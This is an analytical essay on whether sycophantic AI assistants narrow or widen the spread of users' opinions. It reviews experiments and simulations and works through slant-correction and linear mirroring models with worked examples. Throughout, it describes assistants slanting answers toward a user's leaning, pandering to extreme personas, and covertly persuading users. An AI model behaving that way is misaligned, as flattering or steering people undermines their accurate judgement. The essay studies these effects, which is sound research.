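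Some of the added certainty was probably justified, since people's errors in the seven tasks with a correct answer were 0.122 SD smaller after a baseline chat. After a more sycophantic chat, errors were 0.097 SD smaller, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, but certainty rose at least as much as after a baseline chat. In tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty significantly more than the baseline one, and there is no way to check whether people chose better.

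Certainty can also rise when advice is bad. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people and chose difficult questions that the AI would get wrong. Participants could decline to answer. With AI advice available, they answered more questions, were right about a third as often as without it, and were nearly twice as confident. Rising certainty is therefore poor evidence that people have learned something useful. The smaller errors in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are much better evidence, though they cover only seven of the 30 tasks.

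### A model of advice with an expected slant

In an appendix, Conlon and Schwardmann offer a small mathematical model of why advice that favours each user's leaning would bring users together. Its main idea is that people who know an adviser is slanted can correct for the slant and still learn from the remaining information.

Suppose Clara believes that a rent cap would prevent 60 evictions a year in her city, and Ben believes it would prevent 40. Both consult an assistant, which has imperfect evidence pointing to 54. In the model, the assistant trades off two aims. It loses points for straying from its evidence, s, and gains points for leaning towards the user. It picks the message m that maximizes:

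−(m − s)² + 2βdm

Here d is +1 for a user who leans up, such as Clara, and −1 for one who leans down, such as Ben. The number β measures how sycophantic the assistant is. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(m − s) + 2βd = 0, so the best message is:

m = s + βd

The assistant simply adds its slant to the evidence. If β is 10, it tells Clara 64 and Ben 44.

Users don't know β exactly, but they have some idea of its usual size, which we can call β̄. Someone who expects a slant of 10 takes it off again. Clara corrects 64 to 54 and Ben corrects 44 to 54, so they recover the same evidence from different messages. Each then moves part of the way from their earlier belief towards 54. The share of the distance that they move, w, is:

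w = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₐ² + σᵦ²)

The three terms are variances that measure how unsure the user was initially (σᵤ²), how noisy the assistant's evidence is (σₐ²) and how unpredictable its slant is (σᵦ²). Users move further when they are more unsure, and less far when the evidence is noisier or the slant is less predictable. If the variances are 100, 200 and 100, w is 0.25. Clara then moves from 60 to 58.5 and Ben from 40 to 43.5. The gap between them falls from 20 to 15, even though the assistant told Clara a higher number than she already believed.

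In general, if Δμ is the gap before the advice, the change in the gap is:

ΔDivergence = w · [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

When the slant matches what users expect, the first term inside the brackets is zero and the gap shrinks by a fraction w. When the slant is greater than they expect, they mistake part of it for evidence. The table uses the same starting beliefs, evidence and w throughout.

| Actual slant | Slant that users expect | Clara hears, then believes | Ben hears, then believes | Gap (20 before) |
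|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 64, then 58.5 | 44, then 43.5 | 15 |
| 18 | 10 | 72, then 60.5 | 36, then 41.5 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 58, then 59.5 | 50, then 42.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 64, then 61 | 44, then 41 | 20 |
| 18 | 0 | 72, then 63 | 36, then 39 | 24 |

The top two rows resemble the experiment. Users accustomed to a slant of 10 converge when the slant is 10, and converge much less when it rises to 18. The bottom three rows describe naive users, who take every message at face value. They converge less than users who correct for slant, and at a slant of 18 they move apart.

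The formula also implies that two people diverge only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap. In this model, sycophancy therefore most easily separates people who nearly agreed at the start. Clara and Ben start 20 apart, so the unexpected part would have to be more than 10. If they had started at 52 and 48, anything above 2 would be enough.

This model and the one by Batista and Griffiths reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the assistant and the user. Batista and Griffiths's assistant picks examples to fit the user's guess, so its answers carry no information about the world, and its users don't suspect this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every message contains the evidence, however slanted. The third row of the table shows that even naive users converge if the slant is small enough.

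That row also shows why the main results are weak evidence for discounting. They fit users who expect a slant and correct for it, but they fit equally well with naive users and a mild slant. In both cases, the baseline chatbot brings choices together and a more sycophantic one does so less. Nobody asked participants how much slant they expected. The best evidence for discounting is that frequent AI users converged more than people who rarely use AI, but the two groups may differ in many ways besides knowing what to expect. The model explains how validating advice could bring people together, but the experiment has not shown that users correct for the slant.

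### Other explanations

If information causes the convergence, chats with more information should produce more convergence, and in the baseline condition they did. Each additional checkable fact from the chatbot was associated with a gap about 0.09 SD smaller. In tasks with a correct answer, convergence was greater when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of supporting considerations was associated with a gap about 0.12 SD larger. This share predicted convergence better than flattery or agreement did, which fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that the choice of facts matters more than praise.

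These are correlations, and what a chatbot tells someone depends partly on what she tells it. A person determined to send nothing may steer the chat towards reasons for doing so, but would have sent nothing even without the chat. To reduce this problem, Conlon and Schwardmann also rated only the chatbot's reply to the ready-made opening message, which doesn't depend on the user. Tasks with a more supportive first reply again showed less convergence, but tasks differ in other respects too. The strongest causal evidence comes from randomly assigning participants to a more sycophantic chatbot. It shows that the chatbot's instructions affect convergence, but not which of the resulting changes in the chat was responsible.

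Extra time to think is unlikely to explain the convergence on its own, because the more sycophantic chats were just as long as the baseline ones and produced almost no convergence. Within the baseline condition, longer chats did not produce more convergence either, but this is a weak test because every chat lasted roughly three minutes, while the control group had no waiting period. A chat about an unrelated subject, such as the pets in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, would have been a better check. The number of questions the chatbot asked also made no detectable difference.

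Supporting considerations had, if anything, a stronger association with the gap than opposing ones. Each supporting consideration went with a gap about 0.32 SD wider, and each opposing one with a gap about 0.24 SD narrower. The data therefore don't support the idea that opposing arguments count for more because users haven't thought of them yet, so that a few might outweigh a larger number of supporting ones. Opposing considerations also had about the same association with convergence whether the chatbot offered many supporting ones or few, so there was no sign that praise makes criticism easier to accept.

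Answers became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Random error could bring the groups together, as in the coin-flip example, but it would have made those answers less accurate.

The baseline chatbot might also have seemed critical only by contrast with the more sycophantic one, since participants met both. In that case, convergence should have appeared only after people had met both versions. It was already 0.179 SD in the first five tasks, against 0.236 SD in the last five, and the difference could easily be chance. (The paper's text misprints the first figure as 1.79, but its table has the right one.)

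The researchers also checked whether their instructions had made the chatbot unusually balanced. In one test they removed the statement that the user was in a study, and in another they removed the request to be brief. Neither change made the chatbot's first replies noticeably more or less supportive.

### Other assistants and what users want

The result would matter less if the assistants people normally use were far more sycophantic than the one in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages (one for each leaning in each task) to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. But about three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.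 Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, so it can't show whether some models give in more than others as a conversation goes on.

Participants in this experiment showed no preference for sycophancy that might lead companies to make assistants more sycophantic. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.067 points less useful and 0.034 points less enjoyable than the baseline one. About 65 per cent wanted the same chatbot again in a later task. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower with the more sycophantic chatbot, but that is only weak evidence of a real difference. The effects are so small that they suggest a lack of extra demand for sycophancy rather than a dislike of it.

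People wanted AI advice most for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. The baseline chatbot reduced the gap by about 0.20 SD both in tasks where people wanted a chat and in tasks where they would rather have saved it for later, so they weren't seeking out advice where it did the least to bring choices together.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern of preferences. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They rated the two sycophantic versions no more satisfying, respectful or trustworthy than the default, and were less satisfied with a version that put accuracy ahead of agreement. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but with about 50 people in each group, the study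 could have missed a modest effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most objective advice. But the neutral chatbot was told not to take sides, whereas an ordinary default assistant already often takes the user's side. The default in Naveed and Fain's study agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one standard test. The three studies are compatible if people like validation up to roughly the level that assistants now provide, and gain little from more. Companies would then have little reason to make assistants more sycophantic, but would have a commercial reason not to make them much less so. The subject may also matter,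 since people want different things from a chat about a troubled relationship than from one about a tax bill.

### Where the result may not hold

The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform. About 59 per cent had a four-year degree, compared with 34 per cent of American adults. They could earn a small bonus for engaging with the chatbot, so they may have considered its reservations more carefully than a tired person would at home. Each chat lasted a few minutes and dealt with a question the participant would not discuss with the chatbot again.

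The kind of question probably matters more. Participants stated a leaning just after reading about a decision, so few could have had a long-held view to defend. Very few of the tasks touched on party or identity. One asked about a bill, described as bipartisan, that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10 per cent inflation. Another asked about paying for a carbon offset, but the labels on its two buttons were swapped. Excluding this task raises the overall convergence slightly, to 0.237 SD.

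Conlon and Schwardmann accept that validation may have stronger effects on questions tied to identity, citing Rathje and colleagues' work on politics and Cheng and colleagues' work on personal conflicts as signs of this. Their own results on moral tasks don't settle the question. After the adjustment for tasks with two options, the gap shrank by 0.070 SD in moral tasks and by 0.159 SD in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error on the moral estimate is about 0.14, so a baseline chat might bring people together on moral questions as much as on others, or push them slightly apart.

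## How to calculate a change in the spread of beliefs from individual shifts

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the assistant adds the same slant for everyone who leans the same way. That works for two people, but a city has people all along the scale, and an assistant will probably answer someone at 95 differently from someone at 55. A model in which the answer changes steadily with the user's position can cover all of them. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates, except where a study is named.

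### A linear model of mirroring

Suppose a user's position is x, on a scale from 0 to 100, and we can place the assistant's answer on the same scale:

answer = a + bx

The mirroring coefficient, b, is how far the answer shifts when the user's position shifts by one point. If b is 0, everyone hears the same answer, a. If b is 1, the answer follows the user point for point. The user then moves a share w of the distance between her position and the answer. That distance is a + bx − x, so she ends at:

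x + w(a + bx − x) = wa + [1 − w(1 − b)]x

The first term, wa, is the same for everybody, so it moves the whole population without changing the spread. The number in square brackets multiplies all differences between people's beliefs. If it is 0.9, two people who began 20 points apart end up 18 apart, and the SD falls to 0.9 times its original value.

With w = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and one conversation each reduces the SD by 10 per cent. Here are the four people from the first example again, with a set at 25:

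| Person | Position before | Answer | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | 41 |
| Clara | 60 | 55 | 59 |
| Dev | 90 | 70 | 86 |

The SD falls from 29.2 to 26.2, even though all four users heard an answer on their own side of the middle. The assistant sides with its users, as the transcripts would show, but its answers are milder than their own views, so the users move towards the middle.

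If w is between 0 and 1, the spread falls when b is below 1, unless the assistant contradicts people so strongly that they swap sides and end up further out than they began. With w at 0.2, that would take a b below −9. The spread rises if b is above 1, meaning the assistant exaggerates the differences between its users. With w still at 0.2, a b of 1.2 would raise the SD by 4 per cent.

Conlon and Schwardmann's naive users fit the same equation. If the assistant slants its answers by β in each direction, two people on opposite sides hear answers 2β apart, so b is 2β divided by the gap between their initial beliefs. For Clara at 60 and Ben at 40, a slant of 4 gives a b of 0.4 and a slant of 10 gives a b of 1. This is why a slant of 10 left the gap between naive users unchanged at 20.

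### Where the assistant pulls people

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, use a similar equation for AI systems that edit people's social media posts. They point out that there is one position the system leaves alone, which they call the neutral point. In the notation used here it is a/(1 − b), or 50 in the table above. People on either side of it move towards it, and the population's average moves by:

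w(1 − b) × (neutral point − average position)

The neutral point need not be in the middle. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked language models to improve human-written posts while preserving their meaning, Gemma 3 shifted posts in favour of every topic tested except atheism. Across models and topics, the direction of a model's edits correlated only moderately (.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly, so asking an assistant for its opinion is an unreliable way to find its neutral point.

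An off-centre neutral point can explain the puzzle about Clara and her city. Let a be 14 and b be 0.8, which puts the neutral point at 70. Clara, at 60, hears 62 and moves to 60.4. Ben, at 40, hears 46, which is still against the cap, and moves to 41.2. Ana and Dev also hear support for their own side, and they move to 12.4 and 89.2. Clara becomes slightly more extreme after hearing her view endorsed, but the others become less extreme, and the SD falls by 4 per cent.

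### What b and w might be

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) comes close to measuring b. It tested ten language models on political questions and scored their stances on a five-point scale. Replacing one side's preferred terms with the other's shifted the average stance by 0.74 points, and swapping the premises built into the question shifted it by 1.14. To convert these shifts into values of b, we would need to know how far apart on the scale the people who write in these ways are. If they were 3 points apart, b would be about 0.25 for terms and 0.38 for premises. The paper recommends measuring both a model's usual stance and how far that stance moves, which is much the same as measuring a and b separately.

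The value of b also depends on what users reveal. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's stance shifts in response to a user's stated opinion and to an identity label alone. Their combined effect is generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so we can't add them to get b. If a user asks a neutrally worded question and the assistant has no information about her, its answer doesn't mirror her beliefs.

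The closest evidence for w comes from experiments in which people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), people who compromised gave the other estimate an average weight of 0.4, but this average excludes anyone who ignored the other estimate. People probably move less on political questions than on factual estimates. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants changed their opinion ratings in only about 37 per cent of discussions, so an average w of 0.2 could mean that most people didn't move.

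### Replacing a friend instead of silence

Suppose the SD in the city is 25. If people would not otherwise have discussed the rent cap with anyone, the assistant, with a b of 0.5, lowers the SD to 22.5. Now suppose they would otherwise have asked a friend, that friends mirror less, with a b of 0.2, and that people give a friend's answer the same weight as the assistant's. The bracket is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84, and the SD would have fallen to 21. Replacing the friend with the assistant therefore leaves opinion about 7 per cent more spread out (22.5 against 21), even though the assistant narrows it compared with no discussion.

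| Whom people consult | w | b | SD afterwards (25 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 25.0 |
| A friend | 0.2 | 0.2 | 21.0 |
| A friend whose opinion carries less weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 23.0 |
| An assistant | 0.2 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| An assistant that mirrors fully | 0.2 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| An assistant that exaggerates | 0.2 | 1.2 | 26.0 |

Cheng and colleagues found that assistants affirm users more often than humans do, which gives some support to the assumption that friends mirror less. But the third row shows that the result also depends on how much people listen to each source. If they listen to friends only half as much as to an assistant, the assistant narrows the spread of opinion in both comparisons.

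In the model, the assistant gives everyone at the same position the same answer, but friends' answers also vary. Two people at 60 may have friends at 30 and 80. If friends' answers scatter around the line a + bx with an SD of 20, this adds w² × 20², or 16, to the variance. The SD after talking to friends is then 21.4, and the SD after talking to the assistant is only about 5 per cent larger.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who chatted with an assistant to people who didn't chat at all, so their experiment can't show what happens when assistants replace friends. Testing that would require a third group whose members talk the decision over with someone they know.

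### A rule for any set of shifts

Real shifts won't follow a straight line, but there is a formula that holds for all of them. If d is the amount each person moves, then:

Var(x + d) = Var(x) + Var(d) + 2Cov(x, d)

Var is the variance, which is the SD squared. Cov(x, d) is the covariance between starting positions and shifts, which is the average across people of (starting position − average starting position) × (shift − average shift). It is negative when, relative to the average shift, people who start high on the scale tend to move down and people who start low tend to move up.

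The formula doesn't include the average shift, so we can't infer the change in spread from an average shift of zero. In the first four-person example, the shifts were +10, −5, +5 and −10. The variance of the starting positions was 850, the variance of the shifts was 62.5 and the covariance was −175. The new variance is 850 + 62.5 − 350 = 562.5, which gives the SD of 23.7 reported there. If all four people had moved up by 10, the average would have risen by 10 without changing the spread.

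Var(d) can't be negative, so shifts unrelated to people's starting beliefs widen the spread. With a starting SD of 25 and unrelated shifts with an SD of 10, the new SD is 26.9. The spread falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh this effect. The same problem arises in economic research on whether poor countries catch up with rich ones. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) explains that faster growth in poorer countries is necessary but not sufficient for incomes to become less dispersed.

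Measurement error can easily make people appear to be catching up when they aren't. Suppose nobody changes their mind, true positions have an SD of 24, and each survey adds random error with an SD of 7. The recorded SD is 25 both times, but because of regression to the mean, plotting each person's change against their first answer gives a slope of about −0.08. We would expect the same slope from an assistant with a w of 0.2 and a b of 0.6. A researcher who also checked the SD would see that it hadn't changed. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026) applies this check to Indian districts, because regression to the mean could also have produced their apparent catching up.

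### Different paths to the same spread

We can calculate the new spread from the individual shifts, but we can't work backwards. Suppose Ana, Ben, Clara and Dev stand at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Here are three things that might happen to them:

| Person | Before | Nobody moves | Neighbours swap places | Everyone changes sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
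| Ben | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Clara | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The average is 0 and the SD is 1.58 in every column. Two anonymous surveys would produce identical charts whether nobody had moved, two people had become more extreme and two milder, or the whole city had switched to the opposite view. Interviewing the same people twice would distinguish these cases.

A randomized experiment has a subtler version of this problem, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chat. We know only the SD of each group. If these are 25 without a chat and 22.5 with one, the identity implies that the SD of the individual effects is between 2.5 and 47.5. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) derives limits that can be tighter when the scale has fixed ends, but they are no tighter here if both averages are near the middle.

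*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) notes that if the SD is lower after the chat, the effects must be negatively correlated with what people would have said without the chat. This means that people who would otherwise have been high on the scale tended to move down relative to the rest because of the chat.

Equal SDs are harder to interpret. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) combined 169 trials with 58,687 patients and found almost the same variability with antidepressants as with a placebo. The simplest explanation is that the drugs help everyone by about the same amount, but SDs can also be equal if the drugs' effects vary and are negatively correlated with improvement on placebo. In one of the paper's simulations, the drug's effect varied between patients with an SD of 6.5 points on a depression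 scale, and improvement on placebo had an SD of 7.7. By the identity, a correlation of about −0.42 between the two would make the SDs with the drug and with placebo equal. Volkmann and colleagues considered large differences in the effect between patients unlikely, though they couldn't rule them out.

Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, simulated tests of whether a treatment affects people differently and found that all of them often missed substantial differences in small and moderate samples. So an experiment with a hundred people per group that finds no significant change in the SD has not shown that an assistant affects everyone the same way.

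### Other changes that can accompany a narrower spread

The gap between two camps can narrow without the overall spread of beliefs narrowing, because people also differ within each camp. If the camps are equally large, the variance of the whole population is the square of half the gap between their average beliefs, plus the average variance within the camps.

We can use this to convert Conlon and Schwardmann's main result into a change in overall spread. The gap was 1.028 SD without a chat and 0.812 SD after a baseline chat, a fall of about a fifth. In most tasks, about half the participants leaned each way. If the variation within each side stayed the same, the SD of all choices fell by only about 5 per cent. If the SD within each side rose by 6 or 7 per cent, the overall spread didn't fall. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* reports a similar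 pattern, in which differences between regions shrank while inequality within several of the poorer districts rose sharply. In one of them, Akola, the relative spread between subdistricts roughly tripled.

Certainty can rise by the same amount whether people's beliefs converge or diverge. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, advice reduces the variance of a user's own uncertainty by the share w, whatever the advice is, so a w of 0.25 lowers it from 100 to 75. Clara's and Ben's certainty therefore rose by the same amount in every row of the earlier table, including those where the gap between them shrank to 15 or grew to 24.

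Whether a narrower spread makes beliefs more accurate depends on where the truth is. Suppose people guess how many evictions a rent cap would prevent, the average guess is 50 with an SD of 25, and the right answer is 30. An assistant with a w of 0.2, a b of 0.5 and a neutral point of 70 moves the average to 52 and lowers the SD to 22.5. The average guess is now further from the truth, but the typical individual error (the square root of the average squared error) drops from 32.0 to 31.5 because there are fewer extreme guesses. With a neutral point of 90, the SD falls by the same amount, but the average moves to 54 and the typical error rises to 32.9, so the guesses converge but become less accurate by both measures.

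### Where the linear model fails

The model doesn't account for the ends of the scale. If a persuasive assistant pushes all four people in the city up by 20 points, Dev can go only from 90 to 100, so the recorded SD falls from 29.2 to 25.9, although it would have stayed the same without the limit. More generally, as Nestler and Salditt mention, the largest possible variance shrinks as the average approaches the end of a scale. With an average of 50 out of 100 the SD can be as high as 50, but with an average of 90 it can't exceed 30. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this and found that choices without a chat were far from the ends of the scale in most of their tasks. Once they excluded the tasks with two options, convergence wasn't significantly related to the distance from the ends.

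Backlash is a more serious failure, because it makes w negative. *About renegades and outgroup-haters* (2017), a simulation of attitudes between groups, uses a weight that depends on the disagreement D, measured as a fraction of the scale. The weight is (1 − 2D)² when D is below one half and −(2D − 1)² when it is above. Someone at 10 who hears an answer of 30 gives it a weight of 0.36. If she hears 70 instead, the weight is −0.04, and she moves away from the answer, to 7.6.

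Under this rule, less mirroring can backfire. An assistant with a b of 0.5 and a neutral point of 50 never gives an answer more than 25 points from the user's position, so it provokes no backlash. One that tells everybody 70 would push everyone below 20 further away from 70. But it isn't clear how often people react like this. In the first of two experiments in *Is there negative social influence?* (2014), people moved further towards an opinion the more they had initially disagreed with it. The second found some signs that this effect levels off.

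Even without backlash, w may vary with distance. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) reports that people give others' estimates more weight when those estimates are further from their own. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, influence was strongest at intermediate distances and weakened at very large ones. Both studies used estimation tasks, and people with extreme political views could well be more stubborn.

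The average w is not enough to predict the change in spread, because the change also depends on who has the higher w. In the four-person city, the assistant again has a b of 0.5 and a neutral point of 50, and the average w stays at 0.2. If everybody has a w of 0.2, the SD falls by 10 per cent. If Ana and Dev, at the ends, ignore the assistant and the two moderates have a w of 0.4, it falls by only 1 per cent. If Ana and Dev have a w of 0.4 and the moderates ignore the assistant, it falls by 19 per cent. A study that recruits mostly moderates will therefore have little information about the people whose shifts affect the spread most.

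## How to judge a simulated population

The best-known claim that assistants moderate opinion comes from the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in a Financial Times article of 28 March 2026 headed "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". He simulated users with language models instead of interviewing people before and after they used an assistant. The simulation reportedly gives every user the same influence weight, 0.2.

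### What the Financial Times simulated

According to the news site Hvylya, the simulation covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of American political opinion. Each assistant discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half the users came with no information about their politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched users with assistants using YouGov data on which assistants each party's supporters prefer.

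James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), describes how it arrived at each user's final position:

final position = 0.8 × opening position + 0.2 × assistant's answer

Suppose 0 is the far left and 100 the far right, and an assistant answers 60. A user who starts at 95 ends at 88, and one who starts at 40 ends at 44, so both move towards the assistant's answer. Burn-Murdoch reported this pattern for Grok, which pushed most users to the right but drew conservative hardliners back towards the centre (quoted in From Arse to Elbow, *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, 2026). GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled users towards the centre-left by a similar amount.

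### What the simulation measured and what it assumed

For the simulation, Burn-Murdoch measured how assistants answer but assumed how far people move, which in the linear model means fixing w at 0.2.

Any other weight between 0 and 1 would change how far each user moves, but not the direction. The table shows this for the four people in the rent-cap city, using their answers from the earlier example (30 for Ana, 45 for Ben, 55 for Clara and 70 for Dev).

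| Weight | Ana (10 before) | Ben (40) | Clara (60) | Dev (90) | SD (29.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 59.9 | 89.6 | 28.9 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 41 | 59 | 86 | 26.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 80 | 21.9 |

"Assistants moderate their users" fairly describes every row, but the size of the effect ranges from a change too small for any survey to detect in the first row to a one-quarter reduction in the spread in the last.

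The formula also makes moderation hard to avoid, because an average of two positions lies between them. A user at 95 can become more extreme only if the assistant's answer is above 95. The assistants' answers were milder than the hardliners' views, and this is the informative result because Burn-Murdoch could not have known it in advance.

Real people can also become more extreme in a way that the formula excludes. Suppose Clara, at 60, talks to an assistant whose answer is also at 60 but gives her three arguments for the cap that she hadn't thought of. The formula leaves her at 60, though a real person might well move to 65. The validating chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' study raised extremity by 2.68 points. With a weight of 0.2, the formula would reproduce that increase only if the chatbots' answers were, on average, about 13 points more extreme than their users' views.

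The blog From Arse to Elbow questions a different thing, the location of the middle of the scale. After a social media exchange with Burn-Murdoch, it concluded that the source data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some users whom the assistants "moderated" held ordinary Democratic views. This would affect claims about extremity, but not the claim that users' positions converged, because the distance between two people doesn't depend on where the middle is.

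The same blog suggests that opinion stayed divided into two camps after the conversations because the assistants were too agreeable to bring people closer together. The weight is a simpler explanation. Even if the assistants gave everyone the same answer, a weight of 0.2 on that answer would preserve 80 per cent of the distance between any two users.

### Whether 20 per cent is realistic

Burn-Murdoch based the weight on a persuasion experiment published in Science in December 2025. Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in that experiment had instructions to persuade, and that the results don't support a 20 per cent shift for everybody. According to LSE, one of the universities involved, training a chatbot specifically for persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more convincing, and certain prompts made it 27 per cent more convincing. Because the effects depend so much on how developers train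 and instruct a chatbot, a weight from one setting may not fit another.

In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla and co-authors randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD.

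To turn these shifts into weights, we divide them by how far people stood from the position the chatbot argued for. Suppose that distance was 50 points and the SD of attitudes was 25. The open conversation then moved people 9 points, a weight of 0.18, and the quiet persuasion moved them 0.85 points, a weight of 0.017. A different distance would change both weights but not the ratio between them. So a weight of 0.2 is plausible for a conversation in which an assistant openly tries to persuade someone, but about ten times too large for eight weeks in which politics comes up only in passing.

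The experiment used an unmodified chatbot as its baseline, so it can't show how far an unmodified chatbot moves people, which is what the Financial Times set out to simulate. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with a language model, suggests that it does move them. Opinions shifted by −0.96 points in the study's "not far enough" condition and by +0.38 in its "too far" condition. They also shifted by −0.37 in a third condition, in which the model had no side to argue for.

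Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that 0.2 could be too low for some questions. The gap narrowed by about a fifth, which in the linear model implies a w of about 0.21 if their default assistant didn't mirror users at all, and about 0.42 if b was 0.5. But the decisions in their study were mostly new to the participants. Rosen-Birch is right that nobody has established a universal weight of 0.2, and the true weight probably differs a great deal between a new question and a settled political view.

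### Whether model personas can stand in for people

Rosen-Birch also objects that an exchange between two language models is not known to resemble one between a model and a person. How much this matters depends on what the personas have to do in the simulation. According to Rosen-Birch, the Financial Times analysis calculated users' final positions arithmetically, so the personas only had to start with realistic views and express them roughly as real users would. Other simulations also let the persona decide whether it has changed its mind, and recent tests suggest that models do this badly.

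Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, built "digital twins" of 341 people from an earlier experiment. In each of that experiment's three rounds, participants rated a statement about immigration or fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Twelve models received each person's demographic details and personality scores and went through the same steps.

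Even with the best model, the twins' opening ratings had a correlation of only .31 with those of the people they were imitating. People's average rating was about 2.25, while models that reason before answering averaged 1.45 and the other models averaged 2.55. Two thirds of the statements were false, and the reasoning models may have been better at spotting the false ones.

The twins also conformed too much. Among people, the correlation between the size of a revision and the distance to the other participants' average rating was about .32. It was significantly higher in eight of the twelve models, reaching .55 in one. This correlation measures how consistently revisions follow other people's views, not how far they go, so it doesn't estimate w. But Proma and colleagues found that the models also generally changed their ratings more than people did. A city of such twins would probably converge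 faster than a real one.

These twins had thin personas that included nothing about a person's political beliefs. The Financial Times reportedly built its personas from information about those beliefs, so its simulated users probably had more realistic opening views.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether models can predict which arguments persuade people. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged every reply separately. Their error rates ranged from 41 per cent, for GPT-5.5, to 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

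The direction of the errors matters more for a simulated population. Exactly half the replies had changed someone's mind, but the published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 per cent of all replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80 per cent. A researcher who let the model decide whether each reply worked would therefore get more than twice as many changes of mind from Gemini as from GLM, with the same people and the same arguments. Every model also accepted fewer replies when it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer instead of playing the poster. The researcher in effect chooses a weight by choosing a model and a prompt, but doesn't report that weight in the write-up.

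Models and people also responded to different arguments. People were more likely to change their minds after replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. If assistants make users' views converge by giving them new facts, as Conlon and Schwardmann's correlations suggest, simulated users may miss part of the effect.

The forum's users are unusual in inviting disagreement, and someone who shifts only a little may not mark the reply. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) avoids missing these small shifts by asking people for their position before and after they read three messages from others. Each participant had a model counterpart with the same persona, opening position and messages. The real participants' positions changed little overall, with a slight average move towards more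 balanced ones. So even a simulation that gets the direction right can easily exaggerate the size of the change.

### Whether the simulation ignored sycophancy

Rosen-Birch's remaining objection, that the Financial Times completely ignored sycophancy, goes too far. Hvylya quotes Burn-Murdoch as saying that even when the assistants knew a user's politics, conversations on average still steered hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs. So the analysis seems to have included at least one kind of mirroring, though an assistant may mirror a short profile less than someone who has argued with it for half an hour.

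*AI Pandering* (2026) studied longer conversations and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Language models with political personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the persona's opening view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, and did so most with extreme personas.

Both results can be true, because an assistant can shift towards a user's view and still give a milder answer than the user would. Dev moved from 90 to 86 after hearing 70, even though 70 would be serious pandering from an assistant that normally says 50. The moderation would reverse only if the assistant's answers were more extreme than the users' own views, and a count of how many conversations moved towards the user cannot show whether any were.

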